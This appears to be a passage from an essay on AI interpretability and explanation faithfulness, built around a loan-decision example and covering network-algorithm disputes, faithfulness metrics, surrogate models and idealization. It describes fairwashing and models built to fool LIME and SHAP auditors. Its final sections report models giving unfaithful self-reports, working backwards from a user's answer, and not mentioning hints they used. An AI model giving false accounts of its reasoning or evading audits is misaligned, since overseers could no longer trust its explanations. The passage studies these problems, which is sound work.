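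Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix, or square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Such an assignment is a "representation" of the group, and all representations can be built from a few basic ones, the irreducible representations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. Then, for each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses that answer. If the answer is right, the reversal puts every card back where it started. The matrix for "nothing has moved" has the largest possible sum along its diagonal, so the network picks the answer whose final matrix has the largest diagonal sum.

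They had four lines of evidence from their main network. Its outputs followed the predicted diagonal sums. Two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation, and deleting the remainder did not increase the network's error. The weights at the input and output ends contained those two representations and little else. They could extract the multiplied matrices from the middle layer. Finally, deleting the parts the algorithm needed destroyed the network's performance, while deleting the other parts did not reduce it and often improved it.

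Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the sums that reach each middle-layer unit and found only a few distinct values per unit, each corresponding to a particular set of rearrangements, called a coset. One coset might contain every rearrangement that puts the queen in first place.

A unit can test for that set by adding two numbers. One depends on where the first rearrangement leaves the queen, and the other depends on which place the second rearrangement takes a card from to put at the front. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel, say +2 and −2, and the queen must finish in first place. Any total other than zero means it finishes somewhere else. Five cards and five places give 25 such tests, which together identify the full order.

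Stander and colleagues then tested the account by altering 128 networks. When they reversed the sign of one of the two numbers, so that the pairs no longer cancelled, accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to zero. When they reversed both signs, it stayed at 100 per cent. They also made an odder prediction, that the network would do better if its units turned negative totals into positive ones instead of zero. Turning them into zero loses information, so the network needs extra units to recover it. With the change, the average error score fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

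They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account. The outputs would still follow the diagonal sums if the network was counting how many sets contained both the true combination and a possible answer. Deleting the important weights would destroy performance on either theory. They could not find the matrices or the multiplication, except for one very simple representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

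*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the third study, found that each earlier account had left something out. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how such simple units could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the units used their particular numbers, when many choices would cancel in the right places and still give poor answers elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found that each unit's numbers come from a small set of vectors, pictured here as arrows. Each rearrangement of the cards swaps these arrows among themselves. In the most common case there are five arrows, and the network has a unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs. Units built like this use a single representation, as the first team had seen, and take constant values on cosets, as the second had seen.

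Both teams had reported real properties of the units but drawn the wrong conclusions from them, and their tests had not revealed the mistake. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not explain, they got similar results. Failing those tests would have been strong evidence against the account, but passing them was much weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Lan and colleagues, who want shared guidelines for auditing this kind of research, open with this case as a warning. It is therefore better to choose interventions for which the rival explanation predicts a different result.

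Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy faster than trying every input. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee is weak. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The coset account never gave a guarantee above zero, although they accept that the program they wrote for it may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

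He, Wang and colleagues (2026) settled part of the question in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proving that training drives each unit towards a single irreducible representation, for any finite group. The proof concerns an idealized form of training on the complete table of combinations, with units that square their totals, so it supports the first team's observation about individual units more than it supports the team's full algorithm. But Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations a network learns varied with the random numbers at the start of training, and *Math for AI safety* still describes the representations as something researchers discover afterwards. A lender who retrains a model on the same data therefore can't assume that last year's explanation still holds.

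### Choosing between explanations that fit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), with this dispute. They ask how a researcher should choose between two explanations that both fit the evidence, and answer with a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes data that only became available later. A good explanation should also be simple, free of contradictions, testable, and able to connect observations that seemed unrelated.

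They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. Suppose a researcher adds to the points rule an exception for applicants with red front doors. If this raises the log accuracy by 1 and the complexity by 5, the score falls by 4, so the researcher should remove the exception.

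Wu and colleagues' explanation does well by these standards. It accounts for a result they had not designed it to explain. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learned one representation much more often than another, though the matrices were the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, this is because the first needs at least 5 arrows and so 25 units, while the second needs at least 10 arrows and so 100 units.

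The list is not yet a decision procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures of simplicity (the number of things an explanation mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it), which can rank explanations differently. They also judge Wu's kind of proof to be among the most promising methods, though Jaburi helped develop that work. More seriously, training does not guarantee that a network works in a simple way, so simplicity is a reason to test one explanation before another, but the explanation still has to be tested.

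### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Outside mechanistic interpretability, researchers usually score an explanation's faithfulness with one of many formulas. Suppose a second lender's model gives a 0.9 probability of refusal for an applicant with a low income, missed payments and a large loan. A researcher replaces some of these facts with average values and runs the model again.

| Facts left in the application | Probability of refusal |
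|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Low income only | 0.5 |
| Missed payments only | 0.2 |
| Missed payments and large loan | 0.8 |
| Low income and large loan | 0.5 |

One explanation names low income as the reason, and another names missed payments. A measure called sufficiency keeps only the named fact and checks how far the probability drops, with a smaller drop counting as more faithful. The income explanation scores better on this measure, with a drop of 0.4 against 0.7. A second measure, comprehensiveness, removes the named fact, and a larger drop counts as more faithful. The missed-payments explanation scores better here, with a drop of 0.4 against 0.1. Both calculations are correct, but they favor different explanations because, in this model, low income has a moderate effect on its own, while missed payments have a large effect in combination with a large loan.

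In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed eight such measures and found that each involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Some measures check whether attribution scores predict how much the output changes. Others, like the two above, check what happens when the inputs named in the explanation are removed or when only those inputs are kept.

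They argue that the measures disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. The explanation "low income" could mean that the refusal depended on income, or that income was enough to produce it. Until someone says which, there is no definite claim to check. So they advise researchers to choose a measure based on what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves, rather than look for the one correct measure.

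Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in score among the factors. Their example used an approved applicant with a very favourable profile. Shanklin and colleagues think that, on all three considerations, someone close to the approval limit would be a better comparison, because the notice should show the applicant where the application fell short.

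Other choices remain open. In one example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule for such cases, since counting each factor's separate effect also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

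Their diagnosis is convincing, but a lender who may choose among measures has one more chance to pick the most flattering result. Researchers should therefore commit to a measure, and to their reasons for it, before they run it. All eight measures are also limited to testing behavioural faithfulness. They work by changing inputs and observing outputs, so the model that adds points and the model that looks up totals in a table would get identical scores.

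### The interpreter's concepts and aims

If the right measure depends on the purpose, the right explanation may too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

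The dispute over groups shows how much the starting concepts matter. Chughtai and colleagues followed earlier work on addition, in which networks used waves of different frequencies, and looked for the equivalent of those waves in other groups. Stander and colleagues started the same way but changed their minds after looking at a plot of one unit's values. Automated tools also rely on starting assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate "features", assume that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition.

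*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether a network has one true set of parts. A sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on its settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. This looks like a failure only if there is a single right answer. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

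This seems right about the level of detail, but some disagreements still matter. "The network multiplies matrices" and "the network checks where each card ends up" describe different steps, not the same process at different levels of detail, and they predict different results for some interventions.

### Can people understand what networks learn?

All of this work assumes that the network contains something a person could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They imagine that the concepts a machine uses partly overlap with the concepts people have. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort, good explanations and suitable tools. Any that remain are "alien concepts" that nobody could ever translate. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system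 like this, within some class of complexity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The weak form is that people can understand most of what is important.

The paper presents the principle as a conjecture, offers no argument that it is true, and asks other researchers to prove or refute it. It does draw an analogy, again from Deutsch, that just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other. Elsewhere, the paper argues that networks could hardly succeed so often on new data unless they had captured real patterns in the world. That may well be true, but a real pattern can still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

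The analogy with computers is weaker than it looks. With enough paper, a person could imitate the lender's network by doing every multiplication by hand, but this would only reproduce what we can already compute from the weights, and the person would understand the network no better. A researcher who has to decide about a release next month also doesn't have unlimited time.

The evidence so far gives limited support. The successes come mostly from small networks on tasks that mathematicians had already solved. Stander and colleagues say it helped that they could test every possible input, that the network was small, and that the theory of the task was complete. Even so, it took three studies to get an explanation that covers about half of the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks may memorize some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, in which case there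 may be no short explanation to find.

The principle is also hard to test. If researchers fail to understand a network, an optimist can always reply that they need more time, better tools or new concepts. *Evaluating Explanations* requires a theory to make testable predictions, so by its standards this will remain a serious fault until somebody defines the class of complexity.

The weak form is more plausible, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A researcher might explain most of what a model does and still miss the rare cases that matter most to an overseer. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks. And the principle would hold even if only a few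 specialists could understand a network, after years of work.

The conjecture may still be true, but a researcher who can't explain part of a model has no grounds to assume that an explanation exists and will be found later. Whoever decides whether to release the model has to treat that part as unexplained and rely on what they can learn about it from behavioural tests.

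## Simplifying an explanation without misleading its reader

Suppose researchers do manage to explain a model, and the explanation survives their tests. It will probably still be too long for a judge or an applicant to follow. Somebody has to shorten it, and whatever they cut or round off makes it a less exact account of the model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that this loss is often unavoidable. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

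1. The AI works on a complex task.
2. It performs well.
3. People can interpret the explanation of it.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

Developers can seldom make the task simpler, and nobody wants a worse system or an unreadable explanation, so Suzuki and Wang advise giving up the fourth condition, complete faithfulness. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program could use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This amounts to behavioural faithfulness without exceptions.

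### How the proof works

Performance here is measured by perplexity, which is one divided by the probability that the AI system gives to the right answer. A system that gives the right answer a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely answers. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, which here is 3 bits. Lower scores are better, and a system that is certain of the right answer scores zero.

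The measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the output from the input. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code can print it, while a random string's complexity is usually close to its own length.

Interpretability is hard to define, so the proof uses length in its place, on the grounds that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read. For an input x and an output y, the result is:

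−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the AI assigns to y, so the first term is the logarithm of the perplexity. |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with x, and L is the largest number of bits one character takes up (7 for plain English text). C(y|x) is the complexity of the output given the input, and c is a constant that is the same for every AI. The inequality also holds for averages over all the cases the AI handles. The AI's uncertainty about the right output plus the length of the explanation cannot fall much below the complexity of the output, so if the output is complex and the AI is good, the explanation has to be long.

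The reason is fairly simple. Someone who has the explanation knows the probability of every output, so they can give likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The code for y then needs only about −log Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation and the code are enough to reproduce y, which makes them a program for y, and they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. (The second logarithm covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends and the code begins.)

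### How much it requires when outputs are short

A program can always contain the output it has to print, so an output's complexity never exceeds its length by more than a constant. The lender's model has only two outputs, "refuse" and "offer", which one bit can distinguish. The inequality therefore requires almost nothing of an explanation of a loan decision. If the model involves no chance, "The model always refuses this application" is completely faithful in the required sense, but it is no use to the applicant. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation of any single case, but that minimum is tiny here too. Their theorem neither rules out a short, exact account of the lender's model nor shows that one exists.

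Longer outputs require longer explanations, but not always much longer ones. Suppose a language model writes a refusal letter of 2,000 characters with a complexity of 4,000 bits, and the log of its perplexity on the letter is 1,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a complete explanation needs about 425 characters, a short paragraph. The limit becomes severe for outputs of millions of bits, such as large images. It may also be severe if a researcher wants the explanation to reproduce the network's internal states, because the theorem then counts those states as part of the output.

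The complexity of the whole rule that connects applications to the right decisions would be more relevant to a lender. Suzuki and Wang tried measuring this and proved that it gives no useful limit, because a task's true rule can be arbitrarily complex even when a model with a short explanation performs almost as well as any model could. Their advice that governance should assume explanations are always incomplete therefore goes further than their proof, at least for systems that only sort people into a few groups.

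In practice, most overseers need a simplified explanation because the complete one is too long to read. For most large networks, the only complete explanation anyone has is the file of weights. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read English non-stop for a year would get through about 4 billion bits. A model with a billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, takes up 16 billion bits.

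Length is a fair test for ruling explanations out, as long as the limit depends on the reader. Very long texts that people can follow because they are regular don't undermine this test, since they have short equivalents, such as "repeat '01' a million times". A stronger objection is that people use long documents without reading them through. An auditor with six months can look up the relevant parts of a thousand-page record, but an applicant with ten minutes cannot. A short explanation can also be unusable, since a brief, exact formula might take a billion steps to apply, and the theorem doesn't account for calculation time.

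### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

In her case against opaque models, Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box (a system whose workings nobody can follow) must sometimes be wrong, however long it is. If a simple model that explains a lender's black box matched it in every case, the lender could use the simple model instead. So if the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must fail in some cases, and a loan applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

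Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, turns this objection and similar ones into an argument with three premises. The first two are that the explanation calculates something different from what the black box calculates, and that it sometimes gives different results. The third is that an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that have both faults. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they never affected one another. A game theory model explains how vampire bats could have evolved to feed hungry neighbours, although it assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

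Fleisher thinks that LIME's surrogates work in the same way. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many altered versions of the application, for instance by changing the salary or the debts, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most, and reports the facts with the largest weights as important. The black box doesn't add up facts like this, but the false picture has three benefits that he also finds in science. It is simple enough to follow. By setting the influence of minor facts to zero, it marks them as making no important difference. And it directs attention to the pattern the reader cares about. In one case, LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which is true and useful for a developer to know even though LIME's formula is strictly false.

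This is a good answer to the claim that a false explanation can't provide understanding. It is less helpful for judging a particular explanation, since a plain mistake can also make a model simpler, and Fleisher treats the three benefits only as evidence that a distortion is useful. The second benefit also depends on the reader. A physicist knows that molecules interact and takes the zero as a sign that the interactions can be ignored, but an applicant who sees no bar for postcode on a chart will probably conclude that postcode had no effect.

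Rudin's practical advice also still holds. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only age and past failures to appear in court, yet on 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests (models that combine many decision trees) with access to 64 facts. When a checklist does as well as an opaque model, there is little reason to use the opaque model.

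Páez counts this checklist as a surrogate, but its designers trained it on past cases rather than on the forests' decisions. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time can still disagree in as many as 20 per cent of cases. The checklist could therefore replace the forests, but it may not explain their decisions.

### Telling idealization from deception

Some scientific simplifications mislead. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to reduce computation, assumed nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the limit was later removed. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares the model with the ideal gas law. Both are false, so falsehood alone can't explain what is wrong with the Dutch model.

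Her answer is that a distortion is acceptable if it suits the purpose of the explanation, follows a method that somebody can justify, passes a test based on that method, and reaches readers in a form that makes its limits clear. As a working assumption, she borrows a standard from physics, that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She then offers three ways of testing an explanation against it:

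- **Mapping.** The explanation gives the same output as the model for every input.
- **Elimination.** The model's decision stays the same when all the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, or any selection of them, are removed.
- **Probability.** One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Elimination is the most useful of these for a single decision. The refused applicant's 12 points include 4 for income, 3 for the size of the loan and 2 for missed payments, and 10 are enough for a refusal. If the letter leaves out missed payments, an examiner can subtract their 2 points and see that the applicant would still have 10 and be refused. Leaving out the size of the loan fails the test, because without its 3 points the applicant would have 9 and get an offer. It is therefore fair to simplify the explanation to "We refused you because of your income and the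 size of the loan", but not to "because of your income and missed payments", even though missed payments did influence the score.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail by this standard. In one study she cites, even the best method reached just under 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. A threshold of 80 per cent may be too low for a reader who wants the actual reason for a decision, though she accepts that probable reasons can be enough for a developer looking for bugs.

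The purpose of an explanation also determines which distortions do harm. A counterfactual may be accurate about the model but a poor guide to action, because it ignores how one fact affects another in real life. For example, an applicant may be told, correctly, that earning £45,000 would have brought an offer. If the applicant has to change jobs to earn that much, and the model penalises people who are new in a job, the advice may fail. Advice about income may also be practical but leave out that something the applicant cannot change, such as race, had the greatest effect. Sullivan would allow this omission only if the lender makes clear that it is offering advice and not explaining its decision. That condition protects the applicant from misreading the advice, but a judge would still need the explanation.

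### Putting back what was left out

In earlier work, Sullivan was less generous to idealizations. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that only the parts that are at least approximately true have epistemic value, meaning value for knowing or understanding something. The false parts are just convenient. Their main example is again the ideal gas law, which physicists can derive without pretending that molecules never interact. They start from a longer equation:

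PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. The term with B covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C covers groups of three, and so on. In a thin gas V is large, so these terms shrink almost to nothing and leave PV = NkT, the ideal gas law. Assuming that molecules don't interact gives the same law with less work, and the more accurate derivation shows why that assumption is safe here. If the extra terms had not shrunk, the assumption would have led the reader to a false result.

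A defender of idealization could reply that without it, physicists might never have noticed that the interactions were irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that somebody might realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by believing that gas particles are conscious beings who have banished Einstein, and this would not make the belief valuable. They also observe that bias and illusion can stand out as vividly as the results of careful research. They claim only that the usual examples don't show that falsehoods have epistemic value, not that they have proved falsehoods can never have it.

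Whoever is right about value, the argument suggests a good practical check. A simplification is safe if somebody with more time could restore what was left out and reach the same conclusion. The judge can rely on "income and the size of the loan" because an examiner can restore the missed payments and get the same refusal. The check requires somebody to keep the full version, or at least a working copy of the model.

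### Toy surrogates

The comparison with science is harder to apply to a surrogate for a whole model. Páez discusses "toy" surrogates, which are simple enough for people without technical training. In one example, researchers extracted a decision tree from a random forest that sorts patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but in a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

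Páez considers two kinds of idealization and thinks toy surrogates are neither. Galilean idealizations are temporary, and scientists hope to remove them when they can manage the full calculation. A toy surrogate can't be completed this way, because the finished version would be the opaque model again. Aristotelian idealizations strip a situation down to its true causes. Those causes should be the same whoever looks for them, but methods for building surrogates can produce many that are equally accurate and use different facts. Páez concludes that a surrogate's value lies in what it enables people to do with the original model. He requires that it approximate the model "to a reasonable degree" and that researchers test it on users. Such testing is far from standard. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies.

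The point about multiple surrogates is weaker than he suggests. Researchers can experiment on the forest itself, even if there may be no single best simple model for predicting diabetes. If one surrogate uses age and another uses cholesterol, changing each in turn will show whether the forest responds to either. Such tests will rule out some surrogates, though several may remain because a model can rely on two facts that usually occur together.

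Readers can also read too much into a good surrogate. Páez suggests that patients can use the tree to change their habits, since it shows that lower cholesterol and less tobacco affect the classification. But the tree shows how the forest classifies patients, and he accepts that a surrogate doesn't supply knowledge of causes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why improving the model or the explanation wouldn't supply it either. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines how the outcomes come about, so even perfect results on both wouldn't show that the model works as the world does. The explanation can suggest hypotheses, but researchers need theory, experiments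 or other outside evidence to support them.

Oh and Jin write about scientific research, but their argument applies to lending too. A lender's model may correctly predict more defaults in one district, and an explanation may correctly show that the model uses the district to make that prediction. A regulator can then conclude that the model treats people differently by district, but not that living there makes anyone less likely to repay.

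### A surrogate that agrees 95 per cent of the time

Páez leaves open what counts as a reasonable degree of approximation, and a single percentage isn't enough to define it. Suppose the lender builds a short list of rules to imitate its model and compares the two on 1,000 past applications. They agree on 95% of the applications, but all 50 disagreements fall among the 100 self-employed applicants. In each case, the model refused an applicant the rules would have accepted.

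| | Employees | Self-employed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Surrogate agrees with model | 900 (100%) | 50 (50%) | 950 (95%) |
| Model refuses | 180 (20%) | 70 (70%) | 250 (25%) |
| Surrogate refuses | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

For self-employed people, the surrogate agrees with the model about as often as a coin toss would. If the two agree on a share F of all cases and a group makes up a share s of them, agreement within the group can be as low as 1 − (1 − F)/s. Here overall agreement is 95 per cent and the group makes up 10 per cent of applicants, so the lowest possible agreement is 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 50 per cent, which is about what the surrogate achieves. If a group makes up 5 per cent of applicants or fewer, the surrogate could agree with the model on 95 per cent of all cases and still disagree on every case in the group.

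The surrogate is still of some use. An employee who wants to reapply can use the rules as a guide to what the model will do. With no disagreements in 900 cases, the true disagreement rate among employees is probably below about one in 300, as long as future applicants resemble past ones. A revised application may be unusual, so the lender's staff should run it through the real model before the applicant acts on it. A researcher can use the surrogate to decide what to investigate. The 50 disagreements might show that the model reacts to irregular income, which the rules leave out. That would help the researcher repair the model, but deciding whether to release it would still require testing the model itself.

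A judge needs to be more careful. If the applicant is an employee, the surrogate may suggest a reason for the refusal, but it can reach the same result as the model for a different reason, so an expert should test the suggested reason on the model by elimination. If the applicant is self-employed, the judge should not use the surrogate, because it agrees with the model for only half of the people in that group.

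The surrogate would mislead an auditor certifying the model for all applicants or a regulator comparing groups. It refuses 20 per cent of both employees and the self-employed, while the model refuses 20 per cent of employees and 70 per cent of the self-employed. This difference may have a good explanation, but someone relying on the surrogate wouldn't know to look for one. The auditor and regulator should count the model's own decisions instead.

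### When the explainer wants a particular result

The surrogate's errors have so far been accidental, but a lender who wanted to hide the 70 per cent could have produced them on purpose. Many surrogates can agree with a model equally well, so the lender could build twenty and publish the one with equal refusal rates. It could then truthfully say, "Our explanation matches the model in 95 per cent of cases." Aïvodji and colleagues called this sort of practice fairwashing in 2019.

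A model's owner can also build it so that a method meant to explain it faithfully gives misleading results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed how to do this with two methods that test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. A lender could build a model that recognises such inputs and decides them by income, but decides real applications by postcode. An auditor running LIME would see income at the top of the chart, because the chart would mainly reflect how the model treats the artificial applications. The following year, Slack and colleagues showed that owners can manipulate counterfactual explanations too, so that a tiny change to an application leads to a very different counterfactual.

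Later work has paid more attention to choices that involve no tampering. In 2024, Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh used the term "explanation hacking" for exploiting flexible methods to show people only the explanations they will find agreeable. Bordt and Raidl had warned about this kind of exploitation. Lenders could do this, but so could an applicant's lawyer, by searching for a surrogate that makes postcode look decisive.

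A fidelity figure is weaker evidence when the explainer has a stake in the outcome. If a neutral researcher reports 95 per cent fidelity, the remaining 5 per cent may still fall mostly on one group, but not by design. If the lender chose the surrogate, it may have picked one whose errors fall where it wants them. Somebody else should therefore choose the groups and test cases, set the threshold in advance, and run the real model on realistic applications. Pairs of applications that differ in only one plausible detail are useful because a model that responds differently to artificial inputs is less likely to treat them as artificial.

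Using several explanation methods at once also helps a little. Sullivan reports that an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although an attack designed for SHAP also affected LIME. She notes that no agreed way exists to weigh conflicting explanations and that several explanations may confuse people, so this approach probably suits auditors better than applicants.

### What to leave out, flag and keep

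A simplified explanation should leave out only what makes no difference to the answer the reader needs. The designer can remove one fact at a time by setting it to a typical value, run the model again, and keep the cut if the answer stays the same. The designer should also test the cuts together. If the lender refused at 9 points instead of 10, removing the size of the loan would leave the applicant on 9, and removing missed payments would leave them on 10. The applicant would still be refused after either cut alone, but removing both would leave them on 7, with an offer. For an explanation of the whole model, the designer should repeat the tests within each group that the decision affects.

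The designer should state the remaining limits next to the statements they affect, in words the reader can act on. An applicant can act on "Do not rely on these rules if you are self-employed, because the model often decides differently", but learns very little from "Fidelity: 95 per cent". The letter to the applicant with 12 points could add that missed payments also counted against them but did not change the decision. It should say whether a suggested change is known to work on the model or is only a guess about what would help. If a limit could reverse the reader's decision, a warning is not enough, and the designer should replace the surrogate with the model's own results.

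**Keep** whatever somebody would need to undo the simplification:

- the exact version of the model, the lender's limit at the time, and the original application;
- the surrogate, with every disagreement listed by group;
- the other surrogates the lender tried, and its reasons for rejecting them;
- a way for someone independent of the lender to run the model on new cases.

The applicant may never ask for any of this. An auditor will need the last item in particular, because the lender also compiled the other three.

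## Judging a system's own account of its reasoning

A language model that assesses loan applications can explain its decisions in plain English, which is easier to read than any other interpretability output. A judge who can't follow an attribution chart can understand "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size", and so can the applicant. A lender may therefore hope to skip most of this work, but a clear explanation isn't evidence that the model made its decision for the reason it gave.

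### Where the words come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing all the text so far through its layers to choose each one. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing. That collection includes many explanations, so the model learns what a reason for refusing a loan usually looks like. Later they reward it for right answers, which strengthens whatever written steps make those answers more likely. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats written reasoning as one more internal representation, which the model learns because it helps to produce the output. Neither stage normally compares the model's account of its reasoning with the calculation inside the network, so the account can be fluent and sensible but still false.

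It also matters whether a model writes its account before or after its answer. Reasoning written before the answer becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud. A self-report is given afterwards, in reply to a question such as "How did you get that?", so it can't have influenced the answer. A lender that asks its loan model for reasons after a refusal gets a self-report, whereas reasoning the model wrote before its prediction could have influenced that prediction.

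### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's account of its reasoning with what they could trace inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

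The researchers then built an imitation of the network from parts that are easier to label, called features, and traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They found two parallel paths, neither of which carries a 1. In the first, which is approximate, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which is exact but deals only with the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

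The researchers found the same features behind the 95 when they traced it in the longer conversation that included the request for an explanation. The model's reply described a correct method of addition, which a teacher could use to check the answer, but the model had not used that method itself, so the reply lacked explanatory faithfulness. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do them through the many small adjustments to its weights.

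Their own account also has limits. It describes the imitation, which doesn't match the original model perfectly, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did test part of this account on the original model. The last-digit feature was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume in a citation, and replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the last-digit path, but one sum can't show how often self-reports are wrong.

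Reasoning that comes before the answer can mislead as well. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that the user had already got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 was 4. Inside the network, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. A reader would have seen a short, ordinary calculation, although the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

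### How often models mention a hint

It would take too long to trace every answer like this, so researchers usually plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as they stood and once with a hint at one of the answers. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured that answer. Others were suspicious, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, allowed for switches that would have happened by chance, and calculated:

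mention rate = switches where the written reasoning admits using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

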